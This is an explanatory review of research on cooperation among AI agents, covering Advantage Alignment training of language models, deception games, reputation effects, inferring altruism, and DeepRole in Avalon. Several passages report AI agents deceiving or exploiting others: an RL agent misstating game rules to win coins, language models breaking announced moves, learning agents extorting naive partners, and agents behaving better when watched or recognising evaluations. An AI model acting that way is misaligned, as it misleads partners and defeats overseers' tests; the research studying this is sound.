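Agents also have less reason to leave if every new partnership starts badly. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell and colleagues found that agents learned within about 100 episodes that if they left after the first game, their next partner would also start by defecting. Cooperative strategies took over much later, between episodes 100,000 and 1,000,000.

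### Agents that imitate cooperators

Out-for-Tat responds only to a partner's moves, so it stays with a misaligned partner for as long as that partner cooperates. In the mathematical model, each agent's cooperation rate is fixed across rounds, which excludes the most obvious deceiver, an agent that cooperates early and defects late.

In the two-round example, with the divided population, b = 10 and c = 1, an agent that always defects expects 12 points, one that always cooperates expects 12.025, and one that cooperates first and then defects expects 13.025. This third agent gets the better partner that cooperation brings, then gains an extra point by defecting in the second round. An Out-for-Tat partner would respond by leaving, but the episode is already over.

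In a longer series of games, the deceiver could move on to someone new. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, point out that the option to leave makes it harder for partners to discipline each other, because a defector can leave to escape punishment. Even so, substantially more cooperation evolved in their simulations when agents could leave than when they couldn't, partly because the option led cooperative agents to pair up.

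The hazing period described earlier discourages moving on if it is long enough. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses pairs of agents that follow a sequence of moves and start again whenever their moves differ. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and exploiting a cooperating partner gives the exploiter 5. If the sequence starts with one round of mutual defection, an agent that exploits its partner in the second round and then restarts earns 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. Its average of 3 matches what a loyal agent earns in the long run. With two opening rounds of defection, the exploiter repeatedly earns 1, 1, 5 and averages only 2.33, which is less than the loyal agent's long-run average. In simulations, populations tended to settle on longer hazing periods than were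 best for them.

The model also draws every replacement partner from the whole population. In a real pool of available partners, habitual defectors would probably be overrepresented, since their partnerships keep ending. A cooperator that lost a good partner would then be more likely to get a defector next.

If an agent defects in every round because it wants to harm others, Out-for-Tat would protect each victim from a second defection but give the attacker a new partner each time it defects.

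## Language models trained to cooperate without being exploited

An agent that cannot leave a partner can protect itself only through how it responds to that partner's behavior. The agents in the previous section's mathematical model could not do this because they ignored how partners had treated them. A language model can read the whole history of a game and respond to it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement fine-tuning can teach language models to cooperate only with partners who cooperate, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

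### What ordinary reinforcement learning does

The researchers first trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to raise their own reward in self-play. One of the three games was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defected while the other cooperated got 5 and left the other with 0. The prompts called the moves A and B to keep the models from recalling what they had read about the game. In another game, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item was worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both could see all the values.

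Every model became greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started out fairly cooperative but stopped cooperating during training. In Split No-Comm, they learned to claim all of every item, including items worth far more to their partner.

### Trust-and-Split

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so neither player knows what a coin is worth to it until they compare hands. Each sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game scales them down in proportion, so two claims of ten give each player five coins. Both players then see the hands and proposals, which exposes any lie before the next round.

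The pair does best by reporting hands honestly and giving all ten coins to the winning hand. This produces 100 points a round, or an average of 50 each, since both win equally often. If both always claim ten coins, the winning hand earns 50 and the losing hand 5, an average of 27.5 each. So when a player with a losing hand claims everything, it gains 5 points and its partner loses 50. With ordinary training, this small gain was enough to make the models claim all the coins even after reporting their hands honestly, which lost almost half the available points.

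### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Ordinary policy gradient training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better than expected the agent does after taking it. Advantage Alignment, a method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, also counts the partner's advantage. If the two agents are Alice and Bob, Alice's action in round t gets the weight

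A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

- A₁(t) and A₂(t) are Alice's and Bob's advantages in round t.
- The sum Σ runs over all earlier rounds k and measures how well things have been going for Alice.
- γ is the discount factor, which makes recent rounds count more.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, training is ordinary again.

The weight multiplies ∇ log π₁, the direction in which Alice's parameters must move to make the action more likely.

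The added term follows from two assumptions about Bob. He learns to raise his own return, and he chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the move's value to him. Part of that value comes from how Alice treats him afterwards, so she can make a move more likely by treating him better after he makes it. She should therefore treat him well if the earlier rounds went well for her, and keep him from benefiting from his earlier moves if they went badly.

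Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for Alice and +3 for Bob, and defecting has +1 for her and −3 for him. Ordinary training would always favour defecting. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the settings for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weights depend on her last two rounds:

| Alice's advantages in the last two rounds | Weight for cooperating | Weight for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +2, then +1 | +2.4 | −2.4 |
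| −2, then −1 | −4.4 | +4.4 |

In the first row, the sum is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52, and the added term for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2.52, or about 3.4. In experiments with small networks, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned a strategy close to Tit-for-Tat.

The sum measures how well Alice has done, whether or not Bob was responsible, so it is a rough guide to whom she should reward. A large β can also encourage an agent to do badly itself while harming its partner, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one and so increase the added term. Piche and colleagues saw this happen and used the smallest β that reliably kept training away from greedy play.

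### Separating good play from good luck

The training program calculates an advantage by comparing the actual return with an expected return. A second network usually estimates the expected return, but its estimates tend to be unreliable when the agent is a language model. With the group-relative baseline, the program instead plays K complete games with the same random events, including the same hands, and subtracts from each game's return the average return of the other K − 1. If four games return 300, 260, 240 and 220 points, the first has an advantage of 300 − 240 = 60. The agent gets no credit for being dealt winning hands, because the other games had the same hands.

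The researchers also had the agent play about half its training games against earlier versions of itself. They then removed each component in turn and trained each version three times. The table gives average points per round in self-play.

| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
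| No group-relative baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Purely greedy play earns 1, 82.5 and 27.5 points in the three games. Every run without the Advantage Alignment term ended at or near those scores. The baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make returns vary most.

### Payoffs against greedy partners

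For the main comparison, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each game. In Trust-and-Split, its opponents were copies of the same model that had learned to maximise either their own reward (greedy) or the two players' combined reward (cooperative).

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
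| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against a greedy partner, the Advantage Alignment agent earned only 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would have. An agent that cooperated fully in the first round and then claimed everything would average 27.25 and give its partner 30, so the loss is roughly what an agent gives up by cooperating with a stranger for one round. The greedy partner also earned less than a cooperative partner did from the same agent, 30.0 compared with 37.1. The pattern was similar in Split No-Comm, where the Advantage Alignment agent earned 82.0 against a partner that always claimed everything, while an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3.

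These agents were not especially kind to unconditional cooperators, earning 134.0 to their partners' 102.7 in Split No-Comm. They also did not cooperate reliably, since two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in self-play, the other six averaged about 46, close to full cooperation. The method also failed to transfer to another model, Olmo 3 7B, without retuning, and all three attempts ended in malformed output.

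Simply instructing an untrained model to play Tit-for-Tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Partners that train to exploit

A fixed set of greedy opponents is an easier test than an opponent that searches for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents against partners that no longer changed. One partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it. One way it did this was by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B had the information to check this claim, but it used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted the proposal. GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning,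 accepted similar claims in a single run.

The new agents found no way to exploit fixed Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate with them. This is good evidence that one way of searching for weaknesses fails, but it doesn't guarantee that there are none. Tit-for-Tat, like Out-for-Tat, cannot respond to a defection in the last round. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that cooperates nine times and then defects therefore earns 32 points against Tit-for-Tat instead of 30.

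Retaliation, like the threat of losing partners, deters only a partner that wants points. Against a saboteur in Trust-and-Split, Alice can still limit the damage by claiming ten coins every time, which guarantees her at least five, but many real tasks have no such fallback. Hidden goals also limit the training method, which uses the partner's rewards to calculate A₂. Researchers can do this in self-play because they set both agents' rewards, but a developer could not do it with a partner whose goal was hidden. The finished agent does not need the partner's rewards.

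### Treating the partner as a learner

Advantage Alignment assumes that Bob responds to incentives, but it does not account for how his policy changes from one game to the next. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) trained agents that do. A naive agent sees only the current game, while a learning-aware agent sees a long series of games against the same partner. If that partner is naive, it keeps learning during the series.

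The naive partner plays B games in parallel and updates its policy after each batch. A move in one game can therefore affect all B games in later batches. In the update rule of Meulemans and colleagues, each of the learning-aware agent's moves gets the credit

(1/B) × [reward in the rest of this game + reward in all B games of every later batch]

The program then adds up the updates from all B games instead of averaging them, because one move has only a small influence on what the partner learns from a whole batch, and averaging would make that influence vanish as B grew. The rule works without access to the partner's policy or rewards.

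In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive partners, inducing them to cooperate on terms that favoured the extortionist. Defection was rare early in a series, and the learning-aware agents took advantage of this towards the end. When two extortionists trained against each other, both became cooperative because each faced a partner that was harder to exploit.

Whether the agents learned to cooperate depended heavily on the mix of partners in training. A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection. When the group also included naive agents, the learning-aware ones learned to cooperate with each other while extorting the naive ones. They were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work out from its behaviour whether it was worth cooperating with or safe to exploit.

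If an agent keeps learning from its partners, a partner can lead it, one update at a time, towards accepting a bad deal. Fixing the policy of an agent, such as one trained with Advantage Alignment, prevents this manipulation, but the agent then cannot adapt to a trick it never met in training.

### Announcements that do not match moves

Trust-and-Split checks every message against the revealed hands, so honesty is easy to judge. Promises about future moves are harder to use. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move. The agents saw the results and rated one another's reliability before the next round. The agents were prompted to maximise their own payoff and did not have to make the moves they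 announced.

The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in groups made up of a single model.

| Game | Main rule | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners order cheap or expensive dishes and split the bill | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Nobody gets any fish if the total catch is too large | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
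| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses if nobody volunteers | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public Goods | Contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

In the games with the highest rates, over 90% of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the main exception, at 4.5%. These figures depend on plans the models wrote on request, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

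Breaking an announcement counts as deception here only if it gives the speaker an advantage. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. They averaged 2.99 points, while GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

Payoffs could be much less equal in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points in the Diner's Dilemma, while they averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. Announcing last gave Llama more information, but its average fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. However, two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 points more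 than the GPT-5.2 agents.

Honest announcements did not bring cooperation either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents shared a table, they learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. They rated one another more highly as a result, but kept earning 2.00 points each.

A strategy that relies on announcements therefore needs evidence of how they have matched moves in the same game and from the same kind of partner. GPT-5.2's fairly good record in Weakest Link would be a poor guide to its behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma. If there are only two possible moves, a partner that almost always does the opposite of what it announces is as predictable as an honest one. But no such evidence exists in the first round, and Claude broke every announcement it made in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma. An agent that responds to moves, as Tit-for-Tat does, avoids this problem if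 it can see its partner's moves.

### Help that nobody sees

Agents cannot always see each other's moves. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied two agents in a small grid world with two locked doors and only one key. Each agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both earn another point if both doors open. For that to happen, the first agent must drop the key after using it. Because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, the second agent cannot tell whether a key on the floor was left there by its partner or never touched. The researchers call such help a hidden gift.

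Agents trained with each of the nine learning algorithms tested opened both doors less often than agents moving at random. The best policy drops the key once per episode, but agents trained with four of the algorithms stopped dropping it altogether. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When each agent could also see its own last action, agents trained by plain policy gradient learned to share the key, though their success varied widely. The other algorithms tested with this information still failed.

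The researchers also corrected the update to account for how the shared reward depends on a policy that is still changing, which made learning more consistent. In a later version of the paper, Malenfant and Richards report that the correction helped even when each agent calculated it from its own policy alone. An older learning-aware method called LOLA, which also uses the partner's policy, often did about as well but was less stable.

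Neither agent had any reason to keep the key after using it, so these failures came from the difficulty of learning which action had led to the reward. The remedy worked because the giver could connect its own gift with the later reward, but the recipient still could not see the gift. In a social dilemma, where giving leaves the giver worse off, the giver would usually need the recipient to return the favor, and a recipient that cannot see the gift would not know to do so.

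A saboteur that deliberately keeps the key looks the same from across the grid as an agent that has not found it yet, so a strategy of answering harm with harm would either miss the saboteur or punish an innocent partner.

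## Telling altruism from self-interest by watching behaviour

An observer can see that an agent is keeping a key, but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an office worker who walks three blocks to a café when the office has a free coffee machine. If the worker is acting sensibly, the café's coffee must be worth the walk.

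But the colleague may have wanted exercise or been fetching coffee for someone else. In general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. When other agents are present, it can also be unclear whether an agent is acting for its own benefit or because of how its actions affect them.

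### Helping and hindering in a maze

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people resolve this second ambiguity. In the model, an agent with a social goal receives the other agent's expected reward multiplied by a weight, minus a penalty for its own movements. The weight is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The model predicts how the agent would move under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find the goals that best fit its actual moves. This is called inverse planning.

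Twenty adults watched videos of a large and a small agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. Each video stopped at several points, and viewers said whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small agent. In one scenario, the large agent walked over both the flower and the tree, which left its goal unclear, and then moved to block the small agent's path. For both the viewers and the model, this was strong evidence of hindering.

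A rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. It predicted judgements about the flower and tree slightly better, but often could not tell helping from hindering. On that distinction, its correlation with viewers' judgements was 0.44, compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. Pushing someone forward, clearing a path and stepping aside can all be ways of helping, but they look quite different. The experiment measured agreement with human judgement, so it doesn't show how often either model would identify a real agent's goal.

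### A weight on the other's payoff

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover both what an agent wants for itself and how much it cares about others. They assume that each agent i acts to maximise

Rᵢ = rᵢ + wᵢ × (average of the other agents' own rewards)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward and wᵢ is its altruism weight. A selfish agent has a weight of 0. An agent with a weight of 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a weight of −1 values lowering that average as much as raising its own reward. A two-player game is zero-sum if both players have a weight of −1, and the players have the same goal if both have a weight of 1.

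An observer who knows the payoffs can narrow down the weight from single choices. In the table, the first number in each pair is Alice's payoff and the second is the other agent's.

| Alice chooses | Instead of | Her weight must be |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (2, 0) | above −1/3 |
| (2, 4) | (3, 0) | above 0.25 |
| (3, 2) | (1, 4) | below 1 |

In the first choice, (3, 3) is better for both agents, so Alice would pick it with any non-negative weight. The second choice shows some concern for the other agent, since 2 + 4w exceeds 3 only if w is above 0.25. Together, the three choices put Alice's weight between 0.25 and 1. Like the first choice, many everyday acts of cooperation benefit both sides, so they are poor evidence of altruism even when they are sincere.

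### Why one group is not enough

The problem is harder when the observer doesn't know the payoffs. Suppose Alice can pass a tomato to Bob or keep it, and she passes it 73% of the time. If she chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), as in the previous section, with β = 1, then passing is worth 1 point more to her than keeping. Suppose having the tomato is worth 2 points to Bob. Alice might enjoy passing tomatoes, with an own reward of 1 and a weight of 0 on Bob's reward. Or she might get nothing from passing itself but care about Bob, with a weight of 0.5. Both explanations predict the same behaviour with Bob.

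Changing Alice's partner can separate the two explanations. Suppose her new partner is Carol, who values the tomato at 4 points. If Alice merely enjoys passing, she will still do it 73% of the time. If she cares about others, passing is now worth 2 points to her, and she will do it 88% of the time. But the observer also has to learn how much Bob and Carol value the tomato. Their behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, so the observer needs to see them in more than one group too.

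Another ambiguity would remain in a single group even if the observer knew everyone's weight. Suppose a chef gained a point for picking up a plate and lost one for letting go of it. With an adjustment for discounting, these rewards cancel out no matter what the chef does, so they don't affect behaviour and an observer cannot detect them.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups solves both problems, because the behaviour then determines every agent's weight exactly and its own rewards up to an added constant. The change of partners must alter what tends to happen after the agent's actions. Formally, a matrix built from these effects in both groups must have rank 2S − 1, the highest possible, where S is the number of states. In a two-player game, observing three agents in all three pairings can be enough.

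The proof assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, play in equilibrium and give every partner the same weight. The last assumption would fail for a team of saboteurs who help each other and harm everyone else. It also fails for agents that reciprocate.

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated agents that value a partner's payoff in proportion to their belief that the partner does the same. Each agent infers its partner's type from a short list (selfish, altruistic or reciprocating), much as the program DeepRole infers roles in the game Avalon. The agents quickly recognised selfish partners but found it harder to tell reciprocators from altruists, since both give to a cooperative partner. The clearest evidence is how an agent treats someone who has refused to give. If Bob keeps everything and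 Alice still gives to him, she is probably an altruist, but if she refuses him, she could be a reciprocator or selfish.

### From actions to estimates

In practice, observers have limited data and cannot easily check the rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each combination of rewards and weights instead of producing a single answer. They compare two methods.

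The direct method takes a candidate combination, computes how the agents would play in equilibrium if it were true, and calculates how probable the observed actions would then be. Computing a new equilibrium for every candidate is slow.

The policy-first method estimates the agents' policies from their actions, without considering rewards. It then measures how far those policies are from good play under each candidate. If that gap is Δ, the method multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(−cΔ), where c sets how strongly it assumes good play. It repeats this for every group, so a candidate that explains Alice's behaviour with Bob but not with Carol loses probability.

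Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of the gap. The first is the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best policy. The second compares each agent's policy with a noisy best response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The second takes less computation because it needs only the value of each action under the current policies.

### Random games and a kitchen

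The main test used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents, with weights drawn from −5 to 5, could form four different trios. Every method received 200 recorded runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one trio or split equally among the four. The table gives the mean squared error in the estimated weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
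|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, noisy best response | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, gain from switching | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

The total amount of data was the same, so the improvement came from the variety of groups. If random guessing means picking any weight from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 to a miss of about 2.4. So the best method could identify a strongly hostile agent but could easily confuse a selfish agent with a mildly altruistic one.

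The direct method did surprisingly well with one group. The recorded agents played exactly the kind of equilibrium it assumes, which may have helped. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its accuracy fell as the data grew. It also took 6,200 seconds on average in the three-player games, compared with 384 for the best policy-first method.

The second test put two of three chefs at a time in a small kitchen. One chef wanted to deliver soup, another wanted to cook it, and the third wanted to do both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with weights between −0.25 and 0, so they might block each other's way to the pot. The best method's error in the weights was 0.008 when it saw all three pairings and 0.076 when it saw only one. If random guessing is interpreted as before, even an error of 0.008 means a typical miss of about 0.26, which is about as wide as the whole range of the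 chefs' true weights. The test is therefore better evidence that the method can learn what the chefs want than that it can detect slight hostility.

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the estimated rewards and could be set to any level of altruism. A more altruistic setting reliably made the remaining chef better off when the estimates came from all three pairings. With estimates from an older method called MAMQL, it did not reliably help and sometimes made the chef worse off. An observer can cause this problem by mistaking hostility for a personal goal. If a chef blocks the pot to annoy a colleague and the observer concludes that the chef likes standing there, an altruistic partner will help the chef block the pot.

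In an appendix, Villin and Dimitrakakis report that the method's estimates became unreliable when agents acted almost at random or almost always chose the best action. Random behaviour reveals little about an agent's preferences, and perfectly consistent behaviour shows which option it prefers but not by how much. When the method started with almost no assumptions about likely rewards, its estimates of agents' goals were no better than guesses. Estimates of altruism were also more sensitive to the settings than estimates of the agents' own rewards. All the recorded agents had fixed policies, so the tests don't show how well the method would track agents that are still learning.

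### When the agent knows it is watched

A more serious problem is that an agent may behave differently because someone is trying to work out what it wants. Suppose looking kind will be worth v points to Alice later, perhaps because observers will choose her as a partner. Choosing (2, 4) over (3, 0) then shows only that 2 + 4w + v > 3, which means w > (1 − v)/4. If v is 2, the threshold is −0.25, so Alice would make the generous choice even if she were mildly hostile.

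Watching Alice in more groups may not show whether her giving is altruistic or self-interested. If observers reward her with k points for every point she gives away, her choices depend on w + k, where w is the weight she puts on her partner's payoff. Changing her partners cannot separate w from k, because both multiply the partner's payoff.

Alon and colleagues model this problem with a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second purchase. Suppose the apple is worth 7 points to the buyer and is 6 steps away, while the orange is worth 3 and is 4 steps away. If each step subtracts a point, the buyer nets 1 point from the apple and −1 from the orange. A buyer who ignores the seller will probably take the apple and face a high apple price later. A buyer who expects this can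 take the orange instead, and comes out ahead if that lowers the later price of the apple by more than 2.

In simulations, buyers who considered what the seller would infer from their choices revealed less about their preferences. Sellers who anticipated this reinterpreted the buyers' choices or ignored them. The buyers misled the seller because it saved them money, whereas in other experiments researchers have rewarded agents directly for misleading others. However, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated agents so suspicious that they mistook an honest partner's behaviour for trickery and did worse as a result.

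### Evidence that is harder to fake

Harmful acts are more informative than kind ones when an agent knows it is watched. If Alice chooses (2, 0) over (3, 3) in front of observers, she gives up one point and the benefit v of looking kind. Her weight on the other player's payoff must then be below −(1 + v)/3, so the more she had to gain from looking kind, the more hostile she must be. The observer still has to rule out that she chose by mistake.

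A kind act is good evidence of altruism if the agent gives up more than it could gain from a good reputation. Suppose Alice gives up 5 points so that another agent gains 4, and looking kind is worth at most 2 points to her. The weight she puts on the other agent's points, relative to her own, must then be above 0.75. But a saboteur waiting for one large opportunity might value being trusted at far more than 2 points, and the observer may not know about that opportunity.

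Observers can also compare how an agent behaves in public and in private. Among people, the difference is usually small. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and helping others. The effect was stronger in social dilemmas and when people's decisions affected how others would treat them.

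Anonymity can matter much more when a group depends on reputation. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), people played a game in which someone had to clean a river for the benefit of the group. Groups cooperated well when members could identify each other but failed to organise when they were anonymous. Learning agents with a built-in desire for a good reputation showed the same difference. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), models in which agents care only about how rewards are distributed do not predict this difference. A drop in cooperation under anonymity is therefore a sign that some of the cooperation between identifiable members was for the sake of reputation.

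Language models can show a similar difference. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and told them either that their choice would be public or that it would be anonymous. Models trained to reason before answering cooperated about 12 percentage points more often in public, and the others 4 points more often. When their choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against partners with the best possible reputation than against those with a slightly lower one.

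A private test works only if the agent believes nobody is watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six language models as they read prompts from evaluations and from ordinary use. In every model, a simple classifier could tell the two apart with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that recognised a supposedly private test could behave well in it for the same reason it behaves well in public, though this result doesn't show that the models acted on the difference.

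## DeepRole: working out who the spies are in Avalon

In the board game *The Resistance: Avalon*, players can secretly sabotage a shared task, and the group sees only the combined result. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, a program that plays the five-player version. DeepRole only has to work out who has which role, which is a narrower task than recovering an unknown reward because the rules specify each role's goal.

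### The rules

Three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies, one of whom is the Assassin. The Spies know each other, and one member of the Resistance, Merlin, also knows who they are. The other two members of the Resistance know only their own roles.

The game lasts up to five rounds, each with a mission for two or three players. One player proposes a team, and all five vote on it openly and at the same time. If a majority rejects the team, another player proposes one, and the Spies win if five proposals are rejected in the same round. Once a majority approves a team, each member secretly plays a success or fail card. Resistance members must play success, but Spies can play either, and a single fail card makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many fail cards there were, but not who played them.

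The Spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin names the player it believes to be Merlin. If the guess is correct, the Spies win. Otherwise, the Resistance wins.

Merlin therefore has to deceive too, since a player who steers every team away from the Spies is easy to identify. In *Avalon*, WhoaWhoa's collection of logs from 12,228 online games of various sizes, the Resistance completed three missions in 68% of games with Merlin. The Spies still won 57% of all games with Merlin, compared with about 50% of games without him. In five-player games, the Assassin found Merlin 40% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among the three Resistance members.

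A program cannot store a separate strategy for every situation in this game. Each proposal has 10 possible teams and 16 ways for five players to reject it, which makes 160 combinations. The longest game has 25 proposals, so there are at least 160²⁵ situations. That is about 10⁵⁵, which Serrino and colleagues round up to 10⁵⁶, compared with about 10⁴⁷ for chess.

### Learning from regret

DeepRole chooses its moves by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method that researchers developed for games with hidden information and used to build strong poker programs. The program repeatedly works through the game, playing every side. At each decision, it calculates how much better the player would have done by always taking a particular action than by following its current strategy. This difference is the action's regret. The program adds up the regrets and chooses its next strategy by the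 rule

probability of action a = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺ is the accumulated regret, or zero if that total is negative, and the sum runs over all the available actions b.

Suppose a Spy on a mission starts by playing a fail card half the time. Failing the mission would give the Spies a 60% chance of winning and letting it succeed would give them 40%, so the current mixture gives them 50%. The regret is +10 percentage points for failing and −10 for succeeding, so in the next iteration the Spy always fails the mission. After the other players adapt, failing gives the Spies only a 45% chance and succeeding would give them 55%, so the regret for succeeding rises by 10 points and the regret for failing stays the same.

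DeepRole uses a variant called CFR+, which resets a negative total to zero after each iteration. Both actions now have a total of 10, so the Spy returns to choosing each half the time. Under the original method, the total for success would have risen from −10 to 0, and the Spy would have kept failing every mission for at least one more iteration.

These regrets are called "counterfactual" because the program weights them by how likely the other players and chance would be to bring the game to a given point if the player itself were trying to get there. The program therefore keeps improving its play in situations that its current strategy would avoid. At the end, it averages its strategies over the iterations, leaving out the earliest ones.

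### From moves to a belief

There are ten possible pairs of Spies. Either Spy could be the Assassin, and any of the three others could be Merlin, so there are 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 possible assignments of roles. DeepRole starts by giving them equal probability. After a public history h of proposals, votes and mission results, its belief in an assignment ρ is

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × C(h, ρ) × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅

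- b(ρ) is the starting probability, 1/60.
- πᵢ is the probability that player i would have acted as it did if it had the role and knowledge that ρ gives it.
- C(h, ρ) is 0 if the history makes ρ impossible and 1 otherwise.
- The sign ∝ means that the program finally scales the 60 results so that they add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule with the players' strategies as the likelihood. The strategies come from CFR, so DeepRole infers the other players' roles by assuming they play as it would in their position. It needs no examples of human games, but its inferences can be wrong if the others play differently.

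The factor C accounts for the secret cards. The π terms treat each player separately, but a mission's result depends on several players together. Serrino and colleagues note in their conference slides that poker programs do not need this correction because every bet is public.

### One update, worked through

Suppose players 1 and 2 go on the first mission and one fail card appears. Two of the five players are Spies, so before the mission an outside observer gives each player a 0.40 chance of being a Spy. For simplicity, ignore the votes and assume that each Spy on a mission plays a fail card with probability 0.8, independently of the other.

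| Possible Spies | Number of pairs | Chance of exactly one fail card | New probability of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.0625 |
| One from the mission and one from outside it | 6 | 0.80 | 0.15625 |
| Two players from outside the mission | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the ten pairs remain possible. Player 1 belongs to four of them, and adding up their probabilities gives 0.0625 + 3 × 0.15625, or about 0.53. Player 3 belongs to two, which gives 0.31.

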